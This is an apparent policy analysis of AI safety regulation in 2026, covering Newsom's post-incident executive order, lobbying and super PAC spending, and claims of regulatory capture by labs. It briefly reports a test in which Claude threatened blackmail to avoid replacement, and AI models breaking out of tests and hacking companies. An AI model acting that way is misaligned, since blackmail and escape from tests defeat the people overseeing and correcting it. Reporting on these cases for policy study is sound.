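Newsom responded to the incidents by asking whether labs should have independent verification organisations working on their premises. This would extend the scheme in SB 813, which grew out of Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's 2019 paper. He also brought forward the deadline for setting up that scheme by eight months, to May 2027. The incidents didn't determine this response, since he could have asked for harsher criminal penalties or more money for cybersecurity. They seem to have created the demand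 for a response, while earlier research supplied the designs. Researchers whose proposal fails may still influence a later law if the proposal is ready when something goes wrong.

Incident reporting is the best example. In 2025 the experts pointed out that in other industries governments collect reports of near misses as well as actual harm. SB 53 as signed requires a lab to report a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, so a model that hacks a company without hurting anyone can easily fall outside the requirement. Newsom's order asked the agency to consider including such cases, but only after a real hack, even though the state already had the experts' advice.

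Politics may also explain the order. In his press releases, Newsom attacks President Trump and Congress for inaction almost as energetically as he discusses AI. He also leaves office in January, so his successor would have to sign any resulting law and deal with the companies' complaints. Recommending strict rules so close to leaving is much less politically risky than signing SB 1047 would have been in 2024. The incidents may have been the main reason for the order, and politics may have made it easy to issue.

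Newsom may have lowered his standard of evidence before the summer's incidents. In *California's AI contradiction*, the R Street Institute complains that an executive order he signed in March 2026 lacked the analysis he had demanded in his veto. The comparison is a little unfair because the order dealt mainly with the state's own use and purchase of AI, where a government needs less proof before it sets conditions.

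Five days after the September order, Newsom named four advisers: Hadfield; Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), said they would consult technical safety researchers. They had less than eight weeks, compared with about nine months for the first group, and the order had already listed the main proposals to consider. Hadfield was also advising on an expansion of her own idea. She knows the subject better than almost anyone, but somebody with no stake in the idea might have been quicker to see problems with it.

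The recommendations, published on 18 November, went beyond that list. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards and have the power to cap recursive self-improvement. Labs would have to undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. The advisers may have contributed these additions, but the agency wrote the report after consulting them and the state's emergency office, so the advisers' own influence is unclear.

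None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature takes up the recommendations, readers can compare its bill with them to see whether lawmakers keep outside testing this time.

### International reports and government institutes

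Governments also fund ongoing sources of expertise. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025, for which Yoshua Bengio led nearly 100 experts from 30 countries. It summarises research and doesn't recommend particular policies, so it has no recommendations to compare a law with, as the California report does.

Its clearest documented use is in California, where both of the Assembly committee's analyses of SB 53 borrowed its description of an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove useless, but one that waits may be unprepared for the danger. The committee used this dilemma to argue for a law that would produce more evidence. An opponent could equally cite the risk of acting early to argue for waiting.

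The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its industry reviewers, alongside a longer list of civil society organisations. Reviewers from these labs can correct mistakes about systems that only they have seen in detail, but they can also press for softer wording. The list of reviewers doesn't show which they did.

The committee also cited individual experiments. In one, students at MIT used chatbots to look for ways to cause a pandemic, and within an hour the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and explained how to make them. In another, researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and it produced 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. The committee also described Anthropic's test in which Claude, told that it would be replaced, indicated it would blackmail an engineer.

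Some of this evidence is weaker than its place in a legislative document suggests. The MIT exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't measure how much the chatbots added. It therefore proves little by the California experts' own standard, which concerns risk beyond that of earlier technology. The committee did acknowledge that experts disagree considerably about rogue AI, partly because there was still little evidence.

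Government institutes can affect policy in ways their researchers might not welcome. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill many safety researchers wanted, he supported his decision by citing the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of experts already informing policymakers. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the institute continued to test models.

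The EU has given scientific advisers a more formal role, with a power that Newsom's advisers lacked. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel can, without being asked, alert the Commission to a model that may pose a systemic risk, even if the model falls below the Act's computing threshold. The Commission then decides what to do.

### Whom officials believe

There is little evidence about whom officials trust. Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff about what informs their views. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% named AI, up from 17% a year earlier and about level with experts and web searches. The question covered topics in general, so it doesn't show whom officials trust about AI. Some officials may ask chatbots about AI regulation, in which case they are consulting a product of a company that the regulation might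 bind, whether or not the answer favours the company.

*Lost in Translation* (2025), a paper on public consultation, states that officials tend to rely on the academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI, because the technology changes so fast. The paper offers this as background, not as a finding, but Newsom's order fits the description. The order cites calls by some company leaders for slower development and stricter regulation as a justification for acting. Such calls are persuasive because they seem to go against the company's interest, although a lab can have selfish reasons for wanting rules.

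Some officials do not fully trust the labs. A few unnamed policymakers complained to Curi about the companies' changes of position, but their complaints do not show how common this view is.

Other officials distrust the warnings themselves. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That October David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it. More papers about possible dangers are unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts their source. A hack is harder to dismiss, because the hacked company's own staff can describe what happened.

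## How does the money on each side compare?

AI companies and their investors have raised more political money than safety advocates, but by the end of the 2026 midterm elections the safety side had spent more on races for Congress. Both comparisons depend on which side Anthropic is counted on, since it lobbies for its own business and also funds a campaign for stricter rules.

### Federal lobbying

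OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024.

Much of the increase may be very recent. The same companies reported about $4.4 million for the second quarter, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against big money in politics. If the two groups count the same way, spending rose by about 70% in three months. Anthropic accounted for $1.97 million of the second-quarter total and OpenAI for $1.2 million. A year before, Anthropic had spent $910,000 (Axios, 2025).

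The largest technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the labs. Meta spent the most, $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). But Meta also lobbies on privacy, encryption and children's safety online, so only part of that money concerns AI.

A company's quarterly lobbying filing gives its total spending, the subjects it raised, the names of its lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It does not divide the money between subjects, and it rarely reveals which side the company took. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's subjects in early 2026 included its dispute with the Pentagon, export controls, energy infrastructure and permitting, but the filing does not show how much Anthropic spent on lobbying about safety rules.

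Federal lobbying filings omit much that matters for this subject. They don't cover lobbying in state capitals, where the fights over SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 took place. They also leave out advertising aimed at the public, and the law doesn't treat testimony to Congress or written comments on a proposed rule as lobbying contacts. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so a safety researcher who briefs a senator twice a year probably won't appear by name.

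Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That is what lobbying firms earned from all their clients. Companies include these fees in their own lobbying totals, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

### Super PACs and their donors

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to candidates. It has to name its donors. Nonprofits that spend money on politics usually don't have to, which is why people call them "dark money" groups.

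The best-known industry group, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 as a network with $100 million to spend against tougher AI laws (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push*). It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and its affiliate American Mission supports Republicans.

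The super PAC's filings show less money, almost all of it from four people. By 31 March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife had given $25 million together, which made up 99% of the total.

Donations to Leading the Future then nearly stopped. Its receipts had reached only $75.8 million by 30 June, the month in which Brockman told OpenAI's unhappy staff that he had no plans to give more. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says the group reported no new donations for the following quarter. The group therefore raised about $300,000 in the six months before the last stretch of the election campaign.

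In April the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, almost twice what its super PAC, Leading the Future, had reported to regulators. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) attributes the larger figure to Leading the Future and its affiliated groups together, which include the nonprofit Build American AI. The figure may also have included pledges, such as the second $25 million that the Brockmans never gave.

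Meta has committed $110 million through its own super PACs. It put $45 million into one that fights state AI bills and then $65 million into two others, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). This money got less attention in coverage of the midterms, although states have made the only binding American rules for frontier labs.

The Public First network started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that. Three super PACs are tied to the nonprofit, including Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

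*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic stipulated its gift could not pay for elections. The condition probably matters less than it sounds, because if Anthropic's money pays for an organisation's staff and policy advertising, other donors' money can go to its super PACs. Dario Amodei also gave Public First $1 million.

Smaller groups also contribute to the safety side. The Guardrails Alliance, which took donations from OpenAI employees, calls itself a group of workers and activists. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, set up the super PAC You Can Push Back. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individuals had put a total of $48 million into political races by mid-October.

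*The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a Higher Ground Institute guide, compares the sides only by what super PACs spent on federal races. By 6 November, the industry's groups had spent $27.9 million, while safety groups and those Gage calls "populist", such as the Guardrails Alliance, had spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future's supporters had enough money to close that gap but did not spend it.

The table lists the main figures. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), cited in the table's last row, uses a much broader definition of industry money than Gage does.

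| Money | Amount | Period | Source | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | $7.5 million | July to September 2026 | POGO | Covers every subject, not only safety rules |
| Federal lobbying by the same three | $37 million | From January 2024 | POGO | Includes the $7.5 million above |
| Federal lobbying by Meta | $5.9 million | July to September 2026 | Gold | Much of it is unrelated to AI |
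| Leading the Future's receipts | $75.8 million | To 30 June 2026 | Federal filings | Excludes money raised separately by affiliates |
| Leading the Future and affiliates, by their own account | Over $140 million | To April 2026 | Axios | Includes the super PAC's receipts; no donor list covers all of it |
| Meta's super PACs | $110 million | Committed by February 2026 | Axios | Committed, not necessarily spent |
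| Public First Action, by its own account | $80 million | To 30 June 2026 | Axios | Includes Anthropic's $20 million; pays for more than elections |
| Safety groups and individuals | $48 million | To mid-October 2026 | Curi | Overlaps with the row above and with Gage's safety total |
| Industry super PACs' spending on federal races | $27.9 million | To 6 November 2026 | Gage | Paid largely out of receipts already listed |
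| Safety and populist super PACs' spending on federal races | $44.4 million | To 6 November 2026 | Gage | Includes the Guardrails Alliance |
| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors | Over $180 million | To September 2026 | Campaign Legal Center | Counts Anthropic as industry |

Adding these rows together could count the same money more than once, because money can pass through several groups before it buys an advertisement, and each group may report it. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future transferred $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission between April and June. Adding the two affiliates' receipts to Leading the Future's $75.8 million would give $95.8 million, counting $20 million twice.

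Even totals for the same weeks can differ a lot. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put spending by AI-sceptic groups at $21 million at the end of October, less than half of Gage's figure a week later. Rouhandeh names only two candidates who had received more than $1 million in support from those groups. Alex Bores is not one of them, though he received far more than that, so his race probably explains much of the difference.

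### The Bores primary

Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District and promised to regulate AI at the federal level too. The district is so Democratic that the primary on 23 June 2026 effectively decided the seat.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's spending at roughly $13 million. City & State (2026), citing a Politico tally, puts support for Bores at around $18 million, but that includes Larsen's super PAC. By any of these counts, much more AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him.

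Bores still lost, finishing second to Micah Lasher, a former aide to the outgoing congressman, Jerry Nadler, who had chosen Lasher as his successor. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, the most in any House primary of the cycle.

Leading the Future could reasonably claim success, since it wanted Bores to lose and he did. But *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The industry spent $8 million keeping one well-known advocate of regulation out of Congress, and Lasher may vote much as Bores would have.

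Nobody can know from this race whether the $15 million of support for Bores was wasted or the $8 million of attacks on him worked. Bores might have finished a distant third without the support, or he might have won if both networks had stayed away and voters had heard less about billionaires fighting over him. Nadler's endorsement would have helped Lasher in any case. Working out what the money did would require comparing many similar races, some with AI money and some without, and adjusting for the fact that donors choose where to spend.

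Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that this race was the only election up to then in which both sides of the AI industry had fought over the same seat. His group opposed the Illinois audit law, so he is not neutral, but the spending records support his claim. By Sledge's count, the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

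A super PAC may care less about one seat than about influencing other politicians who are watching the race. If an Ohio state senator decides not to sponsor an audit bill because she remembers what happened to Bores, Leading the Future has influenced policy without leaving any trace in Ohio. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, used this approach in 2024, and a major crypto bill later became law. There is little sign yet that it has worked for AI, and Illinois's governor signed a law requiring audits 13 days after Bores lost.

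### The November elections

Leading the Future's spending was much less conspicuous after the primaries. According to Stan, the group put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races when Sledge analysed the records in late October. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

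The largest sum spent on a competitive race went to a losing candidate. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points.

Public First also lost some races. It spent $857,000 on Scott Singer, a Florida Republican who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported with about $260,000. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he lost the general election. In Colorado, however, it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans, who lost, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

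The candidates' party explains these results better than their donors do. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost.

The same caution applies to the most impressive record of the night. All five candidates whom the Guardrails Alliance opposed lost, as did all six opposed by another group, Tomorrow Together. In North Carolina, the Alliance spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican whom Leading the Future had helped in her primary. The groups may have contributed to some of these defeats. But eleven losses out of eleven are much less surprising than they look, because AI-sceptic groups aimed more than nine-tenths of their attack money at Republicans, by Rouhandeh's figures, in a year when Republicans were losing across the country.

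Super PACs can also raise their win rates by supporting candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, boasted of winning 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by difficulty and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's record needs the same breakdown. The winners of its safe seats may give it access out of gratitude, but its money didn't put them in Congress.

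In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) concede in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that more people named other factors, such as the cost of living and government corruption, and that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. Their concession is more credible because the Center would have liked to claim a victory.

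On the same day, voters decided 40 of 41 local ballot measures against the data centre industry, but opposing data centres is not the same as supporting safety research. Opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A new member of Congress who won by attacking a data centre may have no view on whether a lab should hire an outside auditor, and both sides will now try to persuade her.

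### Donors with a foot in both camps

Anthropic is the hardest donor to assign to one side. It spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and more than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It lobbied on AI safety standards, but also on export controls, which could hold back Chinese competitors. It supported compulsory audits in Illinois, but two years earlier it had asked California to weaken SB 1047.

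The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic's gifts as industry money, while Gage puts the network Anthropic funds on the safety side. Both choices are defensible, but moving a $20 million gift from one side to the other changes the gap by $40 million, which, by Gage's count, is more than the industry's super PACs spent on federal races.

OpenAI is also divided. Its president helped found the industry's main super PAC, but Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the company's workers' donations lined up with Anthropic's side.

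Philanthropy makes up much of the safety side's funding outside elections. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research for about a decade. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most of its grants go to charities, which US law bars from supporting candidates, so the totals in the table don't include those grants. These grants pay for researchers' salaries, fellowships and policy papers, and may influence which proposals are ready when a legislator wants one more than campaign advertising does.

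The funder has long had close ties to people who run AI companies. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers and that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Moskovitz invested early in the company, and Karnofsky eventually went to work there. Another large donor to safety work, Jaan Tallinn, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021.

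Groups with such funders sometimes disagree with Anthropic about regulation, though a critic could fairly suspect them of favouring rules that suit the company. Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, whose campaigning arm sponsored SB 1047, the most important state bill of 2024. Anthropic asked for a narrower bill.

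## Do the labs write their own rules?

Labs have supplied much of the content of the rules that bind them, and some have used their own safety work to argue for weaker ones. Less evidence supports the better-known accusation that labs play up the dangers of AI to get rules that hurt their competitors. Critics often treat the two charges as one, even though their remedies are opposite.

### Two different charges

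The charge about competitors often comes from people who want less regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases it on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported the bans because legal shops had to close for the day. In the AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists and the big labs are the bootleggers. R Street accepts that many advocates are sincere, but argues that their warnings make strict rules respectable and that the cost of complying falls hardest on small firms.

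The other charge, that labs use their own safety work to avoid binding rules, often comes from people who want more regulation. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes companies that called themselves pro-regulation in 2023 and led the voluntary testing that governments then arranged. Much of the industry fought SB 1047, California's attempt to make a few duties compulsory. Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was essential, and fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against the bill.

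If R Street is right, governments should be slower to pass safety laws. It would rather leave safety to insurers, voluntary standards bodies and other private arrangements, which is close to what AI Now objects to. Both could be right about different rules, or even about the same one. A law that requires a lot of paperwork but never stops a dangerous release would burden small firms without changing what large ones do.

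To show that a lab is using regulation to burden its rivals, a critic has to identify a specific clause that the lab asked for, then show that it burdens rivals more and that a cheaper clause would have protected the public just as well. If every developer had to buy a $5 million audit, it would cost 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.025% for one with $20 billion, so the smaller company's burden would be 40 times as heavy. But almost any fixed cost works this way, including the cost of a fire exit. An uneven burden doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary or that the larger company wanted it because it would burden rivals more.

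To show that a lab is avoiding binding rules, a critic needs evidence that the lab cited its own safety work as a reason not to impose a duty, that officials accepted this argument, and that the public ended up with less protection than the duty would have given. A lab that publishes good safety research and also opposes a bill has done nothing suspicious unless it uses the research to defeat the bill.

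### What researchers have counted

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people chosen for their expertise in US AI policy, not at random. Fifteen said industry can gain influence through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems officials think about and which solutions seem reasonable. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten named academic capture, in which companies use funding, computing power or jobs to affect what academics study and say.

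These counts show which channels experts recognise. They don't show that agenda-setting works better than lobbying or happens more often, because an expert who saw it once counts the same as one who sees it every week. With only 17 interviews, the top two channels would have tied if two answers had been different.

The experts mainly feared that capture would leave the United States with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. For example, legislators might spend all the attention they have for AI on a law about biological weapons and do nothing about discrimination. Most of these fears fit AI Now's complaint better than R Street's.

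Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to count instances of regulatory capture in news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology and "playing victim". Two team members separately read the same 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they saw. After settling their disagreements, they had 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none.

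The team's results can't show that capture is nearly everywhere, because of how the team chose the articles. Twenty-five came from a pool that the researchers had collected because the articles were about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the last negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team replaced any story that turned out not to cover AI regulation. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so an estimate of how common it is depends almost entirely on which group is used.

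The readers also disagreed a lot at first. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, agreed on at least one in another 44, and agreed on none in 35. Some disagreements were simple oversights, and discussing each one was a sensible way to settle them. But a different team with the same list might well have reached a different total.

A bigger problem with the figure of 249 is that an instance can count without having changed anything. A company that breaks copyright law or exaggerates what its model can do is counted even if no rule is weaker as a result. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, by contrast, requires a bad outcome that industry helped to produce. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They also want policymakers to treat it as an emergency, but their study doesn't provide the evidence for that.

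The study is more useful as a catalogue. An investigator looking into a particular law could check for each of the 27 mechanisms. The study also records the arguments that accompany them. Forty-nine articles contained an argument for going easier on the industry, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15). None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI is too dangerous for smaller companies to build. The stories stop in March 2025, and people reading them for the study may have been quicker to notice arguments for deregulation if they expected to find them. Still, if the industry's main strategy had been to scare officials into strict rules, it ought to have appeared in the list.

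### Why AI safety rules might be easy to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are especially open to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* summarises three of his reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

These features can reinforce one another. An official who writes a testing rule this year will need people at the labs to tell them next year whether the test still works. Because there are only a handful of labs, they can organise more easily than millions of users can. Adam Thierer, a scholar at the R Street Institute, has observed that established AI companies often write regulation themselves, according to the institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*. Legislators who lack expertise ask the firms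 they mean to regulate for advice.

Regulators need information from labs, but getting it is different from letting labs decide what to do with it. Nobody outside a lab has seen its unreleased models, and a rule written without that knowledge may be useless or impossible to follow. When California's legislature added capability thresholds to SB 53, it used what OpenAI and Google had disclosed about their own models, but neither company had asked for the change. The EU let independent experts lead the drafting of its code and gave companies a chance to comment.

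Metcalf's reasons also leave open whether to regulate early or late. Officials who wait will understand the technology better, but by then the companies may be rich and well connected enough to block regulation.

### Have labs burdened their rivals?

The bills that safety advocates wanted have mostly left small companies alone. SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models, as AI Now points out, and the main duties in SB 53 begin at $500 million in revenue. Anthropic praised SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, while the trade associations objected to it. A lab trying to burden small rivals with paperwork would be expected to object too.

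An exemption makes the problem much smaller than it would be if the law covered every startup that trains a model, but doesn't remove it. A company that grows past the threshold takes on the duties while its competitors are still many times larger. Investors may also worry about a rule years before it applies.

R Street establishes that labs have a motive. It cites research finding that the lead in generative AI has passed between five or six companies, with ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. A company under such pressure might want the government to slow its competitors down. However, R Street doesn't identify a clause that a lab obtained for this purpose. It mentions strict bills in California, New York and Illinois, but in California most of the big labs tried to stop the strictest one in 2024.

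Much of the industry's political effort has gone toward getting fewer rules. Leading the Future and Meta's super PACs committed well over $100 million to that goal, and the trade associations opposed audits wherever they came up. The claim that "the labs want regulation to protect themselves" therefore doesn't describe most of the industry, though it could still be true of Anthropic.

The best evidence for the charge comes from a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nearly 200 American startups objected. Writing as the Little Tech Association, they warned that a ban would put hundreds of US companies out of business and leave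 the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories, who included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, asked for targeted safeguards instead.

Larger companies objected too. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). They argued that open models create competition and let customers control their own data without depending on one supplier. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after people noticed their absence. Anthropic had not signed by 29 July.

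Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of opposing a ban in name while wanting to prohibit whatever makes open-weight models good. Anthropic has never released such a model, so restrictions would cost it nothing and might bring it customers. In June it had complained to a Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba had run a huge "distillation" campaign against it, using the answers of Anthropic's models to train Alibaba's own. The following month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government could sanction foreign models that steal from American companies.

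This is about as close as the record comes to a lab asking the government to act against a rival. It is also a complaint about copying, which a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would have had the same reason to make. The startups' letter shows who would gain from a ban, but inferring from that who asked for one is the mistake Carpenter warned about in his work on drug regulation.

There is also a respectable safety argument for treating open models differently. A lab can fix, restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A law requiring a working off switch would therefore burden open developers most, and might do so even if its drafters had no commercial motive. The charge of self-interest would be much stronger if a lab asked lawmakers to restrict open models that are too weak to help anyone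 cause a disaster, such as those a small company uses to answer customers' emails.

Defenders of open models have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run them. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) argues that the industry's two camps are heading for the same future. That seems too harsh on the startups, which would really lose something. But an official who follows Nvidia's advice on open weights instead of Anthropic's is still following a company's advice.

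### Have labs used safety work to avoid binding rules?

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that techniques companies present as protecting people can also help those companies get around the law. They discuss encryption, synthetic data and federated learning, as well as the evaluation and alignment techniques that frontier labs use.

Federated learning shows how the argument works. Suppose a company wants to improve a phone keyboard by training a model on what people type. If it copies everyone's messages to its own servers, privacy law gives it duties, for example to have a legal reason for holding the messages and to delete them on request. With federated learning, the company sends the model to each phone, where it learns from the messages and sends back only the adjustments to its weights:

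1. The law attaches duties to collecting personal data.
2. The company redesigns its system so that, on its reading, it no longer collects any.
3. It still gets a model trained on what everybody typed.
4. It presents the new design as proof that users are safe and the duties are unnecessary.

*You Still See Me* (2024), an earlier paper with Yew as lead author, describes a real case. Google and Mastercard used a related technique, secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate something from their combined data without showing it to each other. The companies could combine information about their users while suggesting that privacy and data protection laws didn't cover it.

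One objection is that the law seems to be working here. If collecting messages brings duties and a company responds by not collecting them, its users are better off. That depends on what the law was for. Federated learning helps a good deal if the aim was to stop leaks. But if the law was meant to give people a say in what companies learn from them, they have lost that say, and better security doesn't restore it. Yew and Judge are also describing what the techniques do for a company, which is easier to show than why its engineers built them. A technique can protect users and also serve the company's legal interests.

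A frontier lab would in effect be writing its own rules if a safety test or a promise took the place of a legal duty. The clearest example is OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, which asked California to accept a lab's safety arrangements elsewhere in place of the state's own rules. The legislature agreed only to a narrower version, so there is much better evidence of the attempt than of any success.

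In another case, the labs' cooperation may have unintentionally helped Governor Newsom argue that a binding law could wait. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements to test models with OpenAI and Anthropic, which AI Now counts among industry-led voluntary efforts. A month later, Newsom cited the institute's work when he vetoed SB 1047. But he also gave other reasons, and Anthropic had already told him that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's support, though grudging, weakens any claim that it used its safety work to defeat the bill.

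The labs' disagreements weaken this charge as well as the other one. OpenAI sided with Anthropic over audits in Illinois and now sides with Google in Massachusetts. If the labs shared a single plan to escape regulation, their positions would look more consistent. The charge is easier to defend when it is about one company at a particular time, such as OpenAI in August 2025, than when it is about "the labs".

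### The warnings of September 2026

Both charges came up again in September 2026, when the labs began warning more loudly about their own products. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, and OpenAI called on 21 September for US-led international technical standards, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. The heads of both companies said that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release, and they took this message to the United Nations.

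Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), a version of an Associated Press story, suggests that the companies had political goals before the midterm elections and stood to make money from their expected stock market listings. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

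OpenAI was delaying its own stock market listing, on safety grounds according to Altman, which counts against the explanation that the warnings were meant to sell shares. That explanation still has some appeal, because calling a product dangerously powerful also presents it as powerful, and Altman may have had commercial reasons for waiting, since the market was nervous. The election explanation suits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic had given $20 million to a network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, while OpenAI's president had helped fund the other side.

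The warnings also had an obvious cause outside politics. Over the summer, the public had learned that AI models had broken out of tests and hacked real companies. Before the warnings, in late July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the "pacing the frontier" petition, which asked the US government for ways to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Many of them probably own shares in their employers, so they are not disinterested. But a petition that more than a thousand employees chose to sign is harder to explain as a lobbying plan than a chief executive's speech is.

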